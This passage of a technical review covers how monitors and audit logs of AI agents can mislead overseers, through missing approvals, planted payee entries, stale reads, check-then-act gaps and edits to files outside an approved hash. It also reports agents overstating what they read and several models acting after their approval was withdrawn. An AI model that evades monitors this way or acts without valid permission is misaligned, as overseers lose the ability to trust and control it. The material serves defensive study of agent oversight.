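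Kekatos and colleagues then ran a monitor over the recordings with rules such as "a destructive action needs an earlier approval". In the AgentDojo runs, the monitor flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor in effect flagged every action of a risky type. They conclude that a simple list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

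A monitor would make a similar mistake in a company where managers approve deployments by phone. The log would contain the deployment but not the approval, so a replay would give 7/8 no matter how carefully the observer read the log.

Approvals were missing from AgentDojo partly because of the test's design. The user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve a particular action. STAC has more user messages, but only 3 of its 483 runs contained clear permission before the harmful step. In τ-bench, a set of airline and shop tasks in which the agent has to ask before it changes anything, 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%) contained clear permission. A new field for approvals is therefore of little use unless the agent stops to let someone approve. These are all research recordings, so the figures don't show how often companies' own logs lack approvals.

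Missing timestamps make some rules impossible to check. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent may export data only within 24 hours of the user's consent. An export 12 hours after consent follows the rule and an export 48 hours after consent breaks it, but without timestamps both logs contain the same two events in the same order. The researchers had to write their own logs to test this rule.

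A log may also contain information planted by an attacker. In the banking tests, one version of the monitor allowed transfers only to payees that had already appeared in the account data. The researchers added one line of text that imitated such an entry but named the attacker's account. The monitor then accepted 94% of the 403 transfers it had previously flagged. In a similar test with email recipients, it accepted 99% of 203. The monitor's list of known payees was false even though the log had recorded the text accurately.

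The attack stopped working when the monitor accepted only names returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. This change didn't reduce the number of attacks the monitor detected or increase its false alarms. It wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the account service or could forge the lookup.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event, including the time, an approval number and the state before and after the change. The two state fields can reveal some missing entries. If one record shows a file going from version 7 to version 8, and the next shows it going from 9 to 10, the log is missing the change from 8 to 9. The state fields need to contain version numbers for this, because a file can return to earlier contents.

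### What did the agent read?

An auditor also needs to know which version of each item the agent read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that automatically records each shared item an agent fetches, along with its version. When the agent later tries to save its work, the server rejects the save if any of those versions is out of date.

The log of fetches is incomplete because an agent can use information already in its context. In Khan's main test, with 2,100 logged steps, only 26.1% of references to shared items were visible to the server in the step where they occurred. A list the server kept of everything the agent had fetched during the session covered 99.8% of the items the agents said they had used.

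But the agents claimed to have used more than they had. A language-model judge put the share of false claims at 32%, and a human annotator put it at 49%. Khan therefore estimates that the server's list covers less than 70% of the agents' genuine reads. An auditor can use the server's log to find out which version an agent received, but not whether the agent used the information. The agent's own account isn't reliable evidence of that either.

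The server also depends on requests arriving in order. It relies on each agent using HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's transfer protocol that keeps requests on one connection in sequence. HTTP/2 can handle several requests at once, so teams that use it have to route the requests through a suitable proxy or have the agents declare what they have read.

### Records of every transfer

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness make a record whenever information moves between the agent's context, history, memory and environment. This covers eight kinds of transfer, including reading a file, shortening the conversation, saving a memory, taking an action and rolling back. Each record contains:

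- the type of transfer, step, session, time and hash of the previous record
- who acted, who was responsible, which approval applied and how many times the agent had already used that approval
- the identity, hash and trust level of each input
- the same details for each output, with a link to the full text where necessary
- the results of any checks, and the obligations and user instructions still in force
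- for actions and rollbacks, the matching versions of the environment, transcript, memory and server cache

The last item can help an auditor recognise a restored state that never existed. If the files come from before a rollback and the cache still contains the rejected work, the identifiers of the files and the cache won't match. Similarly, an auditor can use the number of times the agent has used an approval to detect that it paid twice after one approval, as in the LangGraph attack.

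To test the format, Shah and Kathrotia created 240 runs, half of them harmless and half with a deliberate fault. There were six types of fault, including forged sources, lost user instructions, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks. They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with standard traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used system for recording what the parts of a program do. The table shows how many faults each method detected, how many harmless runs it flagged, and how often it identified the step where the fault began:

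| Type of record | Faults detected | False alarms | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without checks by a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry traces had times and tool-call numbers but no lasting record of approvals, so a monitor that used them flagged many actions that had permission. The tool-call log caused no false alarms but missed faults that began in the agent's memory or in a rollback. Removing the links between inputs and outputs from the full records reduced the share of correctly identified steps from 98.3% to 48.3%.

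Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults themselves and built the software that recorded them, and each type of fault involves information that their format includes. The 98.3% is therefore good evidence that the extra fields are useful for those faults, but weak evidence of what the method would detect in practice. They didn't test a live deployment. None of the six fault types involved late entries or parallel calls in the wrong order, so the test doesn't show how well the method would handle those problems.

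Recording a transfer takes little time or space. The median time was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer and 81.6 microseconds for the eighth, shortening the conversation. The average record took up 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers needs about half a megabyte. Storing the full text takes additional space, and an agent that works with screenshots may need to store hundreds of megabytes or more per run, because nobody can retake an old screenshot after the page has changed.

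## What may an overseer conclude, and what should an audit record?

Suppose a monitor reads in file A that version 7 is approved and in file D that version 8 is deployed. These readings show only that A contained 7 at one time and D contained 8 at another. Whether an overseer can conclude that the agent deployed without approval, or that an unapproved version is running now, depends on how the monitor took the readings.

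| Claim | Observation that supports it | Error to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the file. | a log entry written after the action, or a lasting trace of it | an entry written before an action that then failed, or a forged entry |
| Version 8 is deployed now. | a reading of D under a lock that the observer still holds | a stale read |
| The agent never sent the file. | a complete log from a recorder that every transfer has to pass through | a missing or late entry, or a route around the recorder |
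| Network access and credentials were on together. | a point-in-time snapshot, or a full history of changes in order | read skew |
| They could have been on together. | a causally consistent snapshot | a message or shared file that the observer didn't track |
| The agent acted on an old approval. | a record of the version the agent received and the version then in force | the agent's own account of what it used |
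| The manager approved this deployment. | an approval of this exact content, checked at the moment of deployment | an approval of something else, or one since withdrawn |

The third claim is the hardest to support. A monitor that polls once a minute and takes 50 milliseconds per check observes the system for only 72 seconds a day. Even if all 1,440 checks find nothing, a two-second violation could have occurred between any two of them. A permanent counter in the harness, like the one for network access, leaves no gaps. If that counter is still at zero in the evening, the harness hasn't switched on network access that day.

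Even strong evidence may support only a narrow claim. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) lists what each kind of proof establishes about a message between agents of different organisations. For example, a witness can confirm the signed summary of a message log, but this doesn't show that anyone received the message.

### Act on an alarm or read again?

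An overseer who gets an alarm can act on it, ignore it or read again. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting is better than ignoring if

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose a needless pause costs 100 euros and an unapproved release left running costs 10,000. The overseer should then pause the agent if p is above about 1%. If one check in 1,000 coincides with a real violation, the monitor with a 2-second window and a false-alarm rate of 3.5% produces about 35 false alarms for each real one. This makes p about 2.8%, so pausing is worthwhile even though nearly all the alarms are false. With the 30-second window and its 92% false-alarm rate, p falls to about 0.1%, and pausing at every alarm would cost more than it saves.

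A second reading is usually better than either choice, provided the monitor uses a more reliable method the second time. A script that locks both files can check in 50 milliseconds whether the violation still exists. But if the agent could do something irreversible in the meantime, such as sending out customer data, the harness should hold that action before the second reading. Delaying an upload by a few seconds does little harm, and nobody can recall the data once it is sent.

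A clean second reading doesn't always clear the agent. Suppose the monitor first reads 7/8 and then, under locks, 8/8. The manager may have approved version 8 before the agent deployed it, in which case the first report was read skew. Or the agent may have deployed it without permission, and the manager approved it a few seconds later. The files look the same in both cases, so the overseer needs a log or a shared version counter that shows which change came first.

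The harm each kind of error would do also determines which kind a monitor's design should risk. If the response is a short pause, the monitor can read the approvals first, which produces more false alarms but fewer misses. If the response is to shut down an agent in the middle of a database migration, the overseer should require a locked second reading before acting.

### Even a true snapshot is old when someone uses it

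Suppose the second reading shows that everything is in order, and the monitor releases its locks and allows the next deployment. If the manager withdraws approval one second later and the agent deploys one second after that, the deployment is unauthorised even though the monitor's reading was correct. Security writers call this check-then-act gap TOCTOU (time of check to time of use).

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a set of test tasks, TOCTOU-Bench, to study this gap in AI agents. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel booking, a workplace chat and an office suite. They removed tasks built around planted instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They checked the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand and marked the task as vulnerable if one call read something that a later call assumed was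 still true. They marked 56 of the 66 tasks as vulnerable.

The label means that a change between the two calls could cause an error. Lilienthal and Hong didn't count how often such changes happen in practice. They tested three defences, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model rephrased the user's instructions to discourage separate checks and actions, for example by asking the agent to confirm the current state immediately before acting. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe plan became vulnerable.
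- **Monitoring the sequence of calls.** GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and marked pairs of tools that could form a risky check and action. A monitor then stopped the agent before it completed such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the correct sequences and 14% in the sequences the agent planned itself.
- **Combining tools.** Software replaced a risky pair with a single tool that ran both steps without waiting for the model in between. In the workplace chat, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

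With all three defences, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. For 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five.

The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It amounts to about eight runs, as does the 14% of vulnerable plans that the monitor detected, so the combined result may count only the runs that the monitor flagged. If it does, most of the vulnerable runs are missing from both percentages. The monitor probably missed so many because it had only the tool descriptions. For example, sending an email after reading a calendar is risky only if the email proposes a free time, which the tool descriptions don't show.

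The shorter gap is the more useful result. If another program changes the relevant data every 20 seconds on average, the chance of a change during the gap falls from 8.5% to 0.4%. The shorter gap offers much less protection against an attacker whose program waits for the check, because a computer can rewrite a small file in well under 80 milliseconds. Lilienthal and Hong call the combined tools atomic, meaning that nothing can come between the two steps, but a tool that makes two separate requests to a service is atomic only if the service locks the data or checks its version.

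### Old values in a model's context

Moving the check closer to the action doesn't update the rest of what a model has read. If a monitoring model reads the approvals first and then spends ten minutes examining a repository, its verdict may depend on approvals that have since changed.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether notifying working agents of changes can solve this problem. In their system, CoAgent, the runtime ranks the agents when they start. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, the runtime adds a notice to the lower-ranked agent's context. That agent then decides whether the change affects its plan and corrects only the steps that depended on the old value.

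In the faulty canary release, for example, agent A repaired the service at 15.7 seconds, and CoAgent then notified agent B, which had built its canary from the old software image. B read the image again and corrected the canary with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The run took 32.8 seconds, about one second more than the uncoordinated run that left the bad canary in place.

Lyu and colleagues compared five ways of running two agents on ten workloads, with ten trials of each combination. Each workload paired an existing task with a second task that the researchers wrote to conflict with it. Five of the existing tasks came from a collection of simulated office tasks and five from one of repairs to live Kubernetes clusters. A trial counted as correct if its result could have come from running the agents one after the other.

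Without coordination, only 13% of trials were correct. Two-phase locking corrected most of the errors but led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents in turn. Letting the agents work freely and restarting one after a conflict was slower than running them in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running them in turn, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and got about 5% fewer trials right.

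The remaining errors came from five of the 100 trials, in which an agent received a notice but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant. A monitor can avoid some of these errors by using notices to prompt the model to reread something while it is still working, and a script to compare version numbers before releasing the verdict. The script compares them without judging whether a change matters, so it can't wrongly dismiss one, but it will reject some verdicts over harmless changes.

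CoAgent sends a notice only when a change goes through one of its registered tools. If a colleague edits a file in an ordinary text editor, neither a working agent nor a monitor gets a notice. CoAgent also blocks actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, until all higher-ranked agents have finished, so that none of those agents can still change what the action relies on.

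### Tie the approval to the exact content

An overseer can close much of the gap by making the action itself conditional. In the running example, the manager approves a particular build of version 8, identified by the hash of its contents, as a replacement for version 7. When the agent asks to deploy, the hosting service does three things in one step:

1. It calculates the hash of the build it is about to install and compares it with the approved hash.
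2. It checks that version 7 is still deployed and that the manager hasn't withdrawn the approval.
3. It installs that build if everything matches, and otherwise refuses.

The approval can be hours old, because the service doesn't rely on anything having stayed the same since then. But it has to install the same bytes it checked. If it checks a file and then reopens the path to install it, another program can replace the file in between. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes this attack on a system for publishing data. Its remedy is to recalculate the hashes just before publication and to publish stored versions that nobody can change.

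The same idea works for a payment in a web browser. A malicious page can show Alice as the recipient until the user clicks "Approve" and then replace her with someone else. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes recording the recipient and amount at approval and comparing them with the request as it leaves the browser. This comparison doesn't depend on when or how often the page changed the payment in between.

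#### What the hash has to cover

A hash check detects changes only to the content that was hashed. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, describes a workflow file that runs a command to create the cloud resources specified in other files in the repository. After a reviewer approves the workflow, someone edits one of those other files so that the deployed program may write to a storage area. The workflow file still matches its approved hash, so the check passes and the new permission takes effect. In a second repository, Hossen used the same kind of edit to lower the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero.

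Hossen examined 5,251 commits (saved changes) in 20 public repositories to find out how often related files change without the approved file. In 542 commits, developers changed at least one file that the approved operation reads. The approved file itself stayed the same in 296 of these, or 54.6%. The commits were all ordinary development, with no attacker involved.

The percentage doesn't apply to repositories in general, because Hossen chose cases in which the approved file leads to other files. It also varied, from 1 of 24 commits where a program generates the workflow files to 145 of 184 where separate files determine what a release installs. Resampling the 20 repositories gave a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. Still, an auditor shouldn't take an unchanged workflow file as evidence that the deployment is the one the reviewer approved.

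One solution is to approve a complete commit and run exactly that commit. Any later edit, even a correction to the documentation, ends the approval, so this is impractical for standing permissions. Hossen suggests a hash over all the files the operation is configured to read. About one commit in ten would then require a new approval.

Compiling the list of files is harder than calculating the hash. When Hossen checked 30 draft lists by hand, 22 needed changes. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, included every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs. Two of the other three records were for a cloud deployment and left out all the files that described the cloud resources, but a reader could not tell from the records that anything was missing. Hossen recommends taking the list from the deployment tool's record of its inputs or from a list kept in the repository, and treating the agent's list as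 a proposal. Even a complete list leaves out software downloaded during the run and the state of the cloud service.

#### Current facts that don't belong together

Content can also stay the same while the permission changes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for problems that the developers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12, the agent did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed in the meantime. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as an edit to the approved script.

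Checking every fact at the moment of action can still give the wrong answer. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for the new version but then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still active. The service separately checks whether any approval is active and whether any approval names the current version. Approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, so the service goes ahead, although no active approval covers version 8.

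This resembles read skew, but a better snapshot wouldn't prevent it, because both facts were true at the same moment. Santos-Grueiro solves this by requiring a single approval that meets all the conditions. Approval 3 fails because it names the wrong version, and approval 4 fails because the manager withdrew it.

If one service stores the approvals and another stores the tickets, the ticket service can't check both in one step. The approval service therefore issues a single-use reservation for the exact change, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step in which it makes the change. The reservation expires after a short, set time, which limits how old the permission can be.

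Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice on their own that an approval had been withdrawn. The instructions stated the rule, but without a notice all five models mostly completed the task anyway, even when a read would have revealed the withdrawal. Prompt notices prevented nearly all unauthorised changes by three of the models and a smaller share by the other two.

In a separate coding test, those three models tried to publish to production after losing permission. A service that checked only the code version accepted all 12 attempts, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. The approval check added less than a millisecond on average, so designers have little reason to leave it to the agent.

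When a log records an approval followed by a deployment, an auditor can conclude only that an approval existed at some time before the deployment. To show that the approval covered the deployment, the log also needs to record which content or version the manager approved, which one the service installed, and the result of the check at installation.

### What each report should contain

A monitor's report needs enough information for a later reader to judge which claims it supports. The following example is for a monitor that reads A, then D, then A again:

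| What to record | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| rule | D must not be greater than A | see which values belong together |
| start and end of the read window | 14:03:07.120 to 14:03:07.150, one clock | find changes during the reading |
| value, version and reading time of each item | A = 8, change 412, read at .120 and .150; D = 8, change 388, read at .135 | find the same versions in the change history |
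| whether writers were stopped | no; all programs kept running | decide whether values could change during the reading |
| moment when all the values held together | 14:03:07.135 | compare the report with other events |
| what the report leaves out | whether the servers really run the version in D; anything between two checks | avoid treating silence as proof |
| time of the verdict and last version check | 14:03:37; still changes 412 and 388 | see how old the information was |

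The monitor can give an exact moment here because A's change number was the same before and after the monitor read D. If the numbers had differed, the monitor should have reported that it couldn't find such a moment. If the report had only one timestamp, a reader would naturally assume that all the values held at that time.

If the monitor locks or pauses anything, the report should name the programs that had to stop, because others may have kept writing. A report based on a log should give the last entry it includes, the longest time an entry can take to arrive, and any gaps. The transfer records that Shah and Kathrotia propose already contain many of the versions and approvals a reader would need.

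If a crash prevents a system from writing a record, Sharif's draft standard requires the system to mark the gap with an error record when it resumes. The system must also raise an alert if its clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. Two clocks can each drift that far in opposite directions without triggering an alert, so an auditor can't reliably order events on two machines if their timestamps are less than 200 milliseconds apart.

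The draft also recommends keeping a second copy of the log, controlled by someone other than the agent's operator, and comparing the two copies hourly or daily. Comparing them can reveal that someone changed or deleted records in one copy, but not that a record was missing from the start.

### The reader usually arrives afterwards

These details matter more if nobody was watching the agent at the time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers who used agents at least once a week. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. When they did look, they tended to skim. They talked most about reviewing the results afterwards.

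Some of them also treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. An agent writes its plan before it acts, so the plan can't show that a file changed halfway through or that an approval expired. A reviewer needs records from the time of the action, including the versions the agent received.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could work without live monitoring because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. Developers may behave differently when agents work for hours, but if they still didn't watch, they would have even more to reconstruct afterwards.

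### What is a report worth as evidence?

Forensic experts face a similar problem when they present a memory dump in court. Ottmann and colleagues follow German legal writing in defining the value of a piece of evidence as the probability that conclusions based on it are true. By this definition, the same report can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. In the alarm example, the first reading has a value of 2.8% as evidence of a violation. A second reading, taken under locks, that confirms the violation has a value close to 100% if the locks stopped every writer.

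Ottmann and colleagues argue that investigators should exclude tools known to copy values incorrectly, then choose from the rest the one that produces the most consistent snapshots and changes the examined system the least. The researchers accept that this isn't always possible, for example because a company can't pause its production server. An expert who has to use a weaker method should tell the court how likely errors are. Because some errors leave no visible sign, the researchers also want the tool to indicate how likely a given snapshot is to contain inconsistencies.

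They also ask how often an inconsistent snapshot suggests incriminating evidence that never existed, and say they know of no research on this. The memory dumps in which one program seemed to contain another's data show that such errors can occur, but not how often they would mislead a court. Someone who accuses an agent's operator based on a monitor's report faces the same uncertainty.

Evidence that justifies a pause may therefore be far too weak to assign blame. A 2.8% chance of a violation was enough to pause the agent briefly, because a needless pause would do little harm. A company that wants to dismiss the operator or report a breach to a regulator needs the order of events, the versions involved and a way to rule out read skew.

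Some companies will also have a legal duty to keep logs. According to Sharif's draft, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The draft also gives a minimum storage period of six months, but attributes it to paragraph 1 in one place and paragraph 3 in another, so companies should check the regulation itself before relying on the draft's list of legal requirements.

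The draft assumes that these duties apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The sentence that Sharif quotes requires a system to record events, but it does not require the values in a report to have ever been true at the same time, so a company could comply with a log that still leads an auditor to conclude 7/8.
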